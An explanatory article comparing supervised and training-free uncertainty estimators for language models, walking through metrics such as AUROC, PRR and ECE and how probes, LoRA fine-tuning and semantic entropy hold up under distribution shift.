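# Supervised and Training-Free Uncertainty Estimators for Language Models under Distribution Shift

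## Two kinds of uncertainty score and how a change of data tests them

Uncertainty estimation for large language models gives each answer a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be correct. Models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can seldom spot the errors by their style. With a usable score, a system can accept answers above some threshold and otherwise reply "I do not know". *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the basic use. There are two kinds of method for producing the score. A *supervised estimator* learns from earlier answers labelled as right, wrong or a grade in between. A *training-free score* uses the model's own probabilities, repeated samples or self-assessment, and is not fitted to correctness labels.

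Supervised estimators usually do better on data that resemble their training data. Papers disagree about how well they do on other data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers that report strong results on new data and several that report failure. No two papers in the literature it surveyed used the same combination of new datasets. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what people mean by a score, new data and doing well.

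*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of asking a model what the drug sotorasib targets. Given identical instructions, the model may answer KRAS G12C (a mutant form of a protein, and correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (a different mutant, and wrong) on the next. To score the answer "KRAS G12C", one training-free method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. Another asks the question ten more times and measures how much the replies disagree. A third shows the model its own answer and takes the probability it gives to the word "true". A supervised estimator instead takes numbers from inside the model and weights them in the way that best separated right from wrong in an earlier collection of marked answers, which may have contained no pharmacology.

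### Scores that need no training

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. The *maximum sequence probability* (MSP) is the probability of the whole answer y given the prompt x, the product of the token probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(y_L | y₁ … y_{L−1}, x)

As an invented example, suppose "KRAS G12C" takes four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.60. The MSP is 0.41. If the model made the same claim in a full sentence, with six more tokens at 0.90 each, the MSP would be 0.22. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens before exponentiating, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the reciprocal of *perplexity*). This length-normalised score is 0.80 for the short answer and 0.86 for the long one, so the longer wording raises it while nearly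 halving the MSP.

Neither treatment of length is right in general. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that normalising assumes expected uncertainty does not depend on length, which is sometimes roughly true. But where the reference answers are short, as in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, a long answer may be more uncertain. A deeper problem is that a low MSP can reflect either doubt about the fact or a choice among phrasings. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares open-ended answering to a multiple-choice test with a synonym of an existing option added. A sensible model splits its probability between the two, so each gets a lower probability than the idea they share.

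*Semantic entropy* deals with the phrasings directly. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in three steps. They sample several answers to the same question. They then group the answers by meaning, placing two in one group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as replies to a question about the capital of France. Finally they add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over groups:

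SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x), where P(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} P(s | x)

Here c runs over the meanings and s over the answers with meaning c. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, and the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

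A second, smaller model trained on pairs of sentences judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues checked its judgements against 300 hand-labelled generations and found them right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages. The score still counts as training-free as the term is used here, because the human labels used to train the smaller model were labels of entailment. Where a provider hides the token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version that replaces P(c | x) with the fraction of samples in each group. If six of ten replies to the sotorasib question mean G12C and four mean G12D, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4) = 0.67. Ten replies with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30.

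That 0.67 is a score for the question, so it is the same whether the model answers G12C or G12D. Semantic entropy can therefore flag the question as risky without distinguishing the right answer from the wrong one. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this in their sampling baseline by giving each answer the probability of the group nearest to it. Sampling also takes more computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the added computation at five to ten times that of a single answer. The method targets only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, errors that vary with the random seed, so a model that repeats the same mistake in all ten samples gets an entropy of zero.

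The remaining approach is to ask the model whether an answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question and a proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". Their score, *P(True)*, is the probability the model assigns to the first option. They found that on short-answer tasks it separates right answers from wrong ones better if the prompt also lists other answers the model sampled for the same question. A cruder variant has the model write its confidence as a percentage.

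P(True) is close to the border between the two families. Kadavath and colleagues found that its values were badly calibrated, typically close to 50%, when the prompt contained no examples, and that adding worked examples improved calibration. But each example includes an answer and a verdict on whether it is correct, so Farquhar and colleagues, who used up to 20 examples, class the method as supervised "in-context". Readers comparing papers have to check which version each one used.

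### Estimators fitted to correctness labels

*Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a general form that covers the supervised family. For each training question, the model produces an answer y, and a scoring function compares it with the reference answer and returns a label z between 0 and 1. The method then extracts a vector of features v from the prompt and answer. The estimator is a function g, fitted so that g(v) comes close to z, and it needs no reference answer at test time. The features can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. For a closed model, Liu and colleagues feed the question and the model's answer into an open model and use the open model's activations.

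The label z deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. It may come from exact match with a reference, word overlap, an entailment model, a person or another language model acting as judge, and these methods disagree. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues observe in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that overlap measures give too much credit to an answer that differs from the reference only by a "not". An estimator fitted to such labels learns to predict word overlap, which may not track correctness as well on the next dataset.

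The simplest supervised estimator is a *probe*. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector of activations, the *hidden state* h. A linear probe turns one such vector into a probability by logistic regression:

P(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)], summed over the labelled answers, where p is the probe's output. The language model stays frozen. A probe trained on correctness labels is an *accuracy probe*. Kossen and colleagues also train probes to predict semantic entropy, which needs no correctness labels. The designer has to choose which layer and token the probe reads. Kossen and colleagues use either the last token of the question, before the model has generated an answer, or the last token of the answer.

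Probes can also be nonlinear. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a widely copied probe. It is a small network that takes a hidden state of 4,096 numbers as input and has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. SAPLMA has about 1.09 million parameters to fit, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe on the same state. The whole dataset contained 6,084 true and false statements.

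In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) used attention weights and token probabilities instead of hidden states, which they argued carry much domain-specific information and so invite overfitting. For each token, their *learned head* takes the attention weights (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) to the few preceding tokens, from every attention head and layer, and the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features across the text, averages the result over the tokens of one factual claim, and outputs the probability that the claim is false. Here too the language model stays frozen and the loss is cross-entropy.

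*Fine-tuning* also changes the features themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add low-rank adapters (LoRA, small trainable matrices inserted into an otherwise fixed model) and train them to predict whether an answer is correct. In one version, a small network on the last layer makes the prediction, and in another, the adapted model answers a yes-or-no question about correctness in words. Kadavath and colleagues fine-tune the entire model together with an extra output that estimates, before the model answers a question, how likely it is to be correct.

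A trained combination of scores is also a supervised estimator, even if every score in it is training-free. One example is a regression on correctness labels that takes MSP and token entropies as inputs. All these methods assume, as Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly, that the patterns linking features to errors in the training examples will also hold for future questions.

### Three ways the data can change

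*Source data* are the data an estimator is trained on, and *target data* are the data it is used on. An *in-distribution* test uses held-out questions from the source datasets, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses other datasets or tasks. In a *leave-one-out* test, researchers train the estimator on several datasets and test it on one they held out. Azaria and Mitchell did this with topics, training on statements about five topics and testing on statements about the sixth.

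"Out of distribution" covers quite different changes in the data. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of features and label, and classifies shifts by which part of that distribution changes. Here the joint distribution is P(f, c), where f is the features an estimator uses and the label c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

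Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change, so P(f) changes while P(c | f) stays the same; *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the same definition. A probe trained on history questions and used on chemistry will receive hidden states from new regions of the space. If each hidden state still implies the same chance of a correct answer, the estimates of a probe that had learned P(c | f) exactly would stay correct. Real probes learn it only approximately, and only where they had data. A few thousand examples in 4,096 dimensions leave most directions almost unconstrained, and the fitted weights in those directions are close to arbitrary. MSP has no fitted weights to extrapolate, but covariate shift can still make it less useful if the new answers all fall in a narrow band of probabilities where the differences mean little.

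Under *concept shift*, the relationship P(c | f) changes. A direction in hidden-state space that correlated with correct answers on trivia may be unrelated to correctness on summaries, or may correlate with incorrect ones, in which case a probe that relies on it can do worse than chance. Concept shift also affects training-free scores, but more narrowly. An MSP of 0.22 may correspond to a different chance of being correct for a one-word answer than for a full sentence. The ranking within each dataset is preserved as long as a higher score still corresponds to a higher chance of being correct. The ranking gets worse when the two datasets are pooled, because single words and sentences are then ranked on the same scale.

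Stacey and colleagues have evidence that something like this happens inside models. They projected hidden states from layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA onto the two directions that best predicted answer quality in the training data. When the training data came from TriviaQA, better and worse answers partly separated, but when it came from a different task, the separation largely disappeared. Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well, so the hidden states still contained the information. Stacey and colleagues conclude that its relation to correctness appears to change between datasets. This inference is reasonable, but there is another possible explanation. If the true relation were curved and each dataset covered a different part of the curve, a linear probe would fail in the same way under covariate shift alone. Under either explanation, someone who has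 only the source-trained probe would get equally unreliable scores on the new data.

The third possibility is that the share of correct answers changes while the features of correct and incorrect answers stay the same. This is called *prior probability shift* or *label shift*, and it happens when the new questions are harder and nothing else changes. Suppose a well-calibrated estimator gives an answer a probability of 0.80 on source data where the model is right 70% of the time, and the model is right only 40% of the time on the target data. Bayes' rule rescales the odds from 4 to 4 × (0.4/0.6) ÷ (0.7/0.3) = 1.14, which is a probability of 0.53. The same correction applies to every answer and never changes their order, so this shift makes the stated probabilities wrong but doesn't affect ranking, for both a probe and MSP. *Shift Happens* contrasts label shift, which is easy to correct, with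 concept shift, which is hard to adapt to because the relationship has changed in an unknown way. Correcting for label shift does require measuring or estimating the new accuracy.

Real datasets seldom contain only one kind of shift, and the kinds are hard to tell apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift. A drop in performance on a new dataset is therefore not enough to tell which kind of shift caused it.

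### Ranking and calibration

Researchers judge scores by whether correct answers get higher confidence than incorrect ones, and by whether answers given 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

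The *prediction-rejection ratio* (PRR) also measures ordering, by what a user would gain from it. One rejects the most uncertain answers step by step, plots the average quality of those that remain, and takes the area under the curve. Then

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for the best possible order − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means the score ranks answers in the best possible order, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative value means that rejecting answers by this score removes good ones faster than chance would. PRR can be computed from graded quality, while AUROC requires a threshold between right and wrong answers. Vashurin and colleagues say the choice of threshold has been quite arbitrary, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

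*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the stated probabilities are from actual accuracy. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, so zero is best. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

Six answers are enough to show how these measures come apart. Here are two sets of confidences for the same answers:

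| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, set A | Confidence, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 4 | right | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.85 |

Three right and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In set A, the right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except answer 4 against answer 3, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. For PRR, we keep the six most confident answers, then the top five, and so on down to one. The accuracy of the kept answers is 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.67, 1.00 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.753. The mean would be 0.808 with the best possible order and 0.50 with random rejection, so PRR is (0.753 − 0.50) / (0.808 − 0.50), or 0.82.

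Set B preserves the order of set A, so AUROC and PRR do not change. But mean confidence in set B is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.50. With two bins of three answers, ECE rises from 0.10 in set A to 0.40 in set B. The opposite failure occurs if all six answers have a confidence of 0.5. ECE is then zero and AUROC is 0.5, so the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers.

Ranking and calibration can therefore fail separately when the data change, and reporting only AUROC or PRR does not show whether the predicted probabilities still match the observed accuracy. This matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold to decide which answers to accept. With a threshold of 0.75, a user would accept two answers in set A, both right, and all six in set B, three of them wrong, although the AUROC is the same for both sets.

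### Where a training-free score still needs labels

A training-free score can rank answers without labels, but choosing a threshold or converting the score into a probability of correctness requires them. A semantic entropy of 0.67 does not indicate how often such answers are wrong, and an MSP of 0.22 is the probability of a string of tokens, not the probability that the answer is true.

Vashurin and colleagues convert raw scores to expected quality in a separate step, fitted on held-out answers of known quality. One method sorts these answers into bins by raw score and reports each bin's average quality, which can change the ranking. The other, a form of isotonic regression, fits a rising, piecewise linear curve from score to expected quality and preserves the ranking. Supervised estimators often go through a similar step. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 of their roughly 20,000 labelled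 examples for *temperature scaling*, which divides the estimator's logits (the values it turns into probabilities) by a single constant chosen on those examples.

The answers used for calibration are also source data. If the link between score and correctness is different for paragraphs, a curve fitted on short trivia answers will assign them the wrong probabilities, and a threshold chosen on the trivia answers will accept too many or too few of them. Shift can therefore distort the level of calibrated MSP probabilities, much as it can with a probe. But a calibration curve that only rises cannot change how MSP ranks the answers, whereas a probe's thousands of weights can reorder them entirely.

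## Models fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is correct

Researchers tested trained estimators on unfamiliar questions before today's large language models existed. The first systems answered only by selecting text from a passage. The trained estimator's lead in those experiments depended heavily on the mix of test questions.

### A calibrator with answers from a second dataset

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) studies a question-answering system that gets some of its questions from a different source than its training data. The system was BERT-base, a small language model of the time, trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. It assigns a probability to every span of the passage and returns the most probable one. The training-free score is the probability of that span, which the paper calls MaxProb and which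 is similar to MSP.

Kamath and colleagues compared it with a *calibrator*, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) trained to predict whether the answer is right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. They used five question-answering datasets other than SQuAD, with one representing data the developer could foresee and another representing data the developer could not, and tried all 20 combinations. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD answers and 1,600 from the foreseen dataset, then tested on 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from the unforeseen one. They measured *coverage* at 80% accuracy, the share of questions the system can answer if 80% of its answers have to be right.

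With MaxProb, the model answered 48.2% of the questions. It answered 53.7% with a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone and 56.1% with one trained on both datasets, using the same total number of labels. On 8,000 questions, the latter gives about 630 more answers than MaxProb. With a perfect ranking, the model would have answered 74.9%.

MaxProb did badly because the same value corresponded to different accuracies in the two halves of the test set. At a MaxProb of 0.6, about 80% of the SQuAD answers were right but only about 45% of the others. When Kamath and colleagues changed the mix, the calibrator ranked answers hardly better than MaxProb if all the test questions came from SQuAD or all came from the unforeseen dataset. So the calibrator had mainly learned to lower its confidence on passages that looked unlike SQuAD. Removing passage length, a feature that differs a lot between datasets,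 lowered coverage to 51.7% and cut the calibrator's advantage over MaxProb by more than half.

The choice of second dataset also mattered. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, each helped most when the other was the target. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When labelled examples from the target dataset were available, retraining the question-answering system on them and using MaxProb worked better than training a calibrator.

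Averaging the answer's probability over 30 runs of the network, with a random part switched off in each, did at least as well as the calibrator without any extra training. It gave a coverage of 57.5% but required 30 times the computation. A calibrator that used these averaged probabilities reached 60.0%. Some of the remaining errors were errors in the labels. Kamath and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA answers that the calibrator had rated highly but exact match had marked wrong, and found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different spans.

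### Good ranking, poor probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues studied this in models that write free text, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They trained the models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". To make the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown, which pushes the predicted probability towards 0.67.

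They then applied the estimator to arithmetic, to LAMBADA (filling in the missing last word of a passage), to writing Python functions, and to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in mathematics. For comparison they trained a second version on TriviaQA and the first three of these tasks. The results for the largest model were:

| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
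|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that an answer is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The score reflects both ranking and calibration.

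The version trained on trivia ranked questions better than chance on every new task, and very well on arithmetic. Its probabilities were much less usable. On arithmetic its Brier score was 0.194, more than four times the score after training on arithmetic, even though the ranking had little room to improve. On LAMBADA its score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because P(IK) was low for nearly every question, including those the model could answer. Calibration plots for the other tasks also showed mostly underconfidence.

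Only GSM8K is out of distribution in both versions. Adding three tasks to the training data raised AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, which is early evidence that variety in the source data helps. The GSM8K Brier scores make both versions look better than they are, because the model fails most of these problems and a low guess is usually close. Calibration also improved, but the estimates went from mostly too low after training on trivia to too high after training on four tasks. A developer with only the source data could not have known which way to correct them.

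Ranking on the new tasks generally improved with model size. But the table compares P(IK) only with a better-trained P(IK), so it doesn't show whether MSP or the entropy of sampled answers would have ranked the same questions better.

### Training through the model's features

Kapoor and colleagues compared trained and training-free methods directly. They used LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and a chat-tuned version of each, and fitted three estimators to the same labelled answers. The first was a probe like Azaria and Mitchell's on the last layer of the frozen model. The second adapted the model with LoRA and put the same small network on top. The third, LoRA with a prompt, took its confidence from the adapted model's yes-or-no reply.

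LoRA changes the hidden states at a small cost in trainable numbers. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying vectors by large matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B A

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. Kapoor and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A probe is trained on fixed hidden states, whereas with LoRA the gradient of the correctness loss also flows back into the layers that produce them, so training can make information about correctness easier to read out.

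Fine-tuning can also damage the model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's token predictions on the answer close to those of the original. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 0.299 without the penalty and 0.108 with it. AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716, so the penalty mostly improved calibration.

The roughly 20,000 labelled answers came from 16 benchmarks. These covered school science (ARC, OpenBookQA, SciQ), common sense (CommonsenseQA, PIQA, HellaSwag), reading comprehension (BoolQ, MultiRC, CosmosQA), mathematical word problems (MathQA), and several sets on entailment and word reference. The main test was MMLU, which was not one of the 16 and has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues also made an open-ended version of MMLU by removing the options, so the model had to write its own answer.

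GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by an average of 8.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 in philosophy to 14.8 in anatomy and in mathematics. The average difference was 4.5 points for GPT-4 and 16.8 for a substring search for the reference answer.

On multiple-choice MMLU, all three trained estimators, including the frozen probe, beat the training-free scores. On the open-ended version, good performance required LoRA with the prompt. Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning gave good calibration there but ranked answers very poorly, while asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage ranked answers better but was poorly calibrated. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the best zero-shot prompting result from any model, including LLaMA-3, ranked answers worse than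 their weakest fine-tuned model, LLaMA-2 7B. The advantage of fine-tuning appeared with about 1,000 labelled answers.

### New subjects, new formats and questions without an answer

The change from the training pool to MMLU is already a distribution shift, and Kapoor and colleagues examined its effect across subjects. They used a classifier trained on text embeddings to estimate that almost none of the 20,000 training questions belonged to the social sciences, one of MMLU's four broad areas. LoRA with the prompt still ranked and calibrated answers about as well there as in the other three areas.

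The format test kept the subject matter the same but applied estimators trained on multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones, and vice versa. Going from multiple choice to open-ended was harder, and the frozen probe failed to transfer in that direction. LoRA with the prompt did almost as well as an estimator trained on open-ended questions. It even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended questions, so training the probe on the right format did not make up for its frozen features.

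This is the paper's strongest result in favour of supervised estimators. However, the format test compared them with the zero-shot classifier, a version of P(True) without worked examples. For multiple-choice questions, that is a weaker baseline than the probability the model gives to the option it chose, which also needs no training. Kapoor and colleagues' own results show that this probability works well on MMLU and improves as models get better.

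It is less clear why the prompt should help. One plausible reason is that the adapted model still produces its confidence through its original output layer, which pretraining has already fitted to a huge range of text, while a new network on top is trained only on the source data. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers trained LoRA adapters to state a confidence and moved them to other checkpoints of the model. They concluded from early experiments that using each checkpoint's existing output layer, instead of transferring a separate confidence head, was crucial to the transfer. But they changed only the model and did not run a comparable test with changed data.

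The last of the three tests used SelfAware, a dataset that mixes answerable questions with questions that have no known answer. LoRA with the prompt gave calibrated probabilities on the answerable questions and assigned lower confidence to the unanswerable ones than the zero-shot classifier did. How far this generalises may depend on how clearly a question's wording shows that it is unanswerable. Kamath and colleagues had run a similar test on SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions closely resemble the answerable ones, and declared a question unanswerable when confidence fell below a threshold. The calibrator scored 54.0% exact match and MaxProb 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common verdict.

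### Learning which questions tend to be missed

An estimator can score well without checking any answer. If a model is usually right about geography and usually wrong about chemistry, the estimator can separate many right answers from wrong ones just by identifying the subject. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to listening to a friend who speaks many languages while holding a spreadsheet of how often she makes mistakes in each. A listener who recognises the language by its sound can estimate how likely she is to be wrong without understanding a word.

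An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Half the training questions are on subject A, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are on subject B, where it is right 30% of the time. The estimator gives every answer in A a confidence of 0.9 and every answer in B a confidence of 0.3. With 100 questions in each subject, there are 120 right answers, 90 of them in A, and 80 wrong answers, 70 of them in B. Now draw one right and one wrong answer at random:

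- The right one comes from A and the wrong one from B with probability 0.75 × 0.875 = 0.656. The estimator orders this pair correctly.
- Both come from the same subject with probability 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.313. They have the same confidence, and a tie counts as half.
- The right one comes from B and the wrong one from A with probability 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.031. The estimator orders this pair wrongly.

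AUROC is 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81, which is higher than the average for the fine-tuned models above, even though this estimator ignores the answer. It is also perfectly calibrated on these data, with an ECE of zero. On a dataset with a single new subject, however, it gives every answer the same confidence, so all pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5. Its calibration there depends on which subject the new one happens to resemble. If the new subject resembles A but the model answers only 60% of its questions correctly, every estimate is 0.3 too high.

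Held-out tests on the source data cannot reveal this shortcut, because it works there. The shortcut also makes a pooled benchmark hard to interpret, since in a test set of 57 subjects, much of an estimator's AUROC can come from distinguishing easy subjects from hard ones.

Kadavath and colleagues had already worried that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general. They took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data, and looked at the TriviaQA questions that only one of them answered correctly (650 for the first model and 826 for the second). The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the second got right. The second model's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only the first got right. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to the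 model, but the difference is only about 0.06.

P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it can answer a question correctly, depends on the information in the prompt as well as the question's subject. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, although they had trained the model to predict P(IK) only on questions without accompanying articles.

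Kapoor and colleagues tested the shortcut by replacing the model's answers in the training set with incorrect answer options, while keeping the questions and correctness labels. A question that the model had answered correctly now appeared with a wrong answer and the label "correct". Since the labels no longer depended on the answers shown, an estimator could learn only which questions the model tended to get right.

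The estimator trained this way did surprisingly well, roughly matching the frozen probe, but it performed significantly worse than LoRA with the prompt trained on the real answers. Question cues were therefore enough to reach the probe's performance, while the fine-tuned model's further improvement required a link between question and answer. The test cannot show how much the original estimator relied on question cues, since an estimator trained on real answers may use them too.

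Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings, which contain nothing from inside the answering model, and these were competitive with the probe on open-ended MMLU. This removes the main reason to think that the probe was using anything beyond the kind of question, though similar scores do not prove that the methods use the same information. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) similarly concludes that cues in the question often inflate results on hallucination benchmarks. With those cues controlled, the model's own awareness contributed substantially less than earlier work had reported.

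Correctness predictors that see only the question can perform similarly on one dataset and differ widely on others. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a linear probe on hidden states for TriviaQA questions, taken before the model had produced any answer, and compared it with classifiers on OpenAI's text embeddings. The embedding classifiers were slightly ahead on TriviaQA. On other datasets they did much worse, while the probe held up considerably better, except on GSM8K, where it stayed near chance regardless of the amount of data. The paper takes this as evidence that hidden states carry a signal of the model's own competence. The results also fit a more modest reading, that hidden states encode general difficulty in a form that transfers better than embeddings do.

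A correctness predictor can succeed under distribution shift without self-knowledge, since a model with more knowledge of the subject can evaluate answers from any source. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, trained to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers, ranked them better than LLaMA-2 7B did when trained to judge its own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) extends the idea by training one predictor on many models' answers.

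### How far the test data were from the training pool

With 16 benchmarks in the pool, few ordinary test questions are very unfamiliar. Multiple-choice MMLU, for example, resembles ARC, OpenBookQA and SciQ in form and partly in content. The format test kept the subjects the same, and only one of Kapoor and colleagues' tests changed the subject, task and answer format together. In that test, three of the models wrote Python programs for 62 easy LeetCode problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the test cases. Neither the training data nor the temperature-scaling data included code.

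| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, zero-shot | AUROC, LoRA with prompt | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, LoRA with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

Fine-tuning raised AUROC by at least 0.19 for all three models. Calibration improved a lot for one and got slightly worse for the other two. The sample is small, however. Only two of LLaMA-2 7B's 62 programs (3.2%) were correct, so its AUROC of 0.800 depends on where those two ranked. At that accuracy, an ECE of 0.464 means that the average confidence was close to 50%. As with P(IK) in 2022, the ranking carried over to the new task better than the probabilities did.

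Another limit is that Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned only models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. Training-free scores may also have performed unusually poorly on these models. Zero-shot self-assessment improved somewhat with model accuracy, so fine-tuning's lead could be smaller on a stronger model.

Work with frozen probes suggests that transfer depends heavily on how far the new data is from the training data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to other datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but did not transfer consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematical reasoning.

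## Whether hidden states carry one correctness signal or one per task

A linear probe is one direction in hidden-state space plus an offset. It transfers to a new task if correct and incorrect answers differ there along roughly the same direction as in its training data. Transfer therefore depends on whether the language model has one direction that marks correct answers on every task or a different one for each task. Researchers have published evidence for both.

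### Strong results close to the training data

Azaria and Mitchell's tests of their SAPLMA probe on held-out topics seemed to favour a common signal. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they ran true and false statements through OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which have 32 layers each, and trained a probe on each of five layers from the 16th to the last. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue against a common signal in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, but they count these tests among the promising early results because the probes judged statements on the unseen topic accurately. However, the test statements differed little from the training statements except in topic. Both came from the same purpose-built collection, and the models read the statements rather than writing them.

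Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, compared a similar probe with training-free scores on eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families. They took 34,000 facts from Wikipedia, such as Victor Hugo's birth in France, and made a false version of each by replacing the object with another of the same type (France with China). They trained the probe, a small network on layer 24, on about 54,000 of these statements. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Like AUROC, AUPRC measures ranking, but random guessing scores the share of positive cases, here 0.5. The probe beat the average log-probability of the statement's tokens by about 0.3. The only training-free score that came close to the probe was the confidence Mistral 7B Instruct stated in words.

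In another experiment, the probe had to predict whether the model would correctly answer short factual questions from PopQA, given only the question. It again outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, and most of their scores were near chance, including agreement among ten sampled answers. But one baseline was weaker than it needed to be, because Mahaut and colleagues used the average log-probability of the question's tokens, whereas MSP uses the probability of the answer. A probe given only questions can also do well by learning which kinds the model tends to get wrong.

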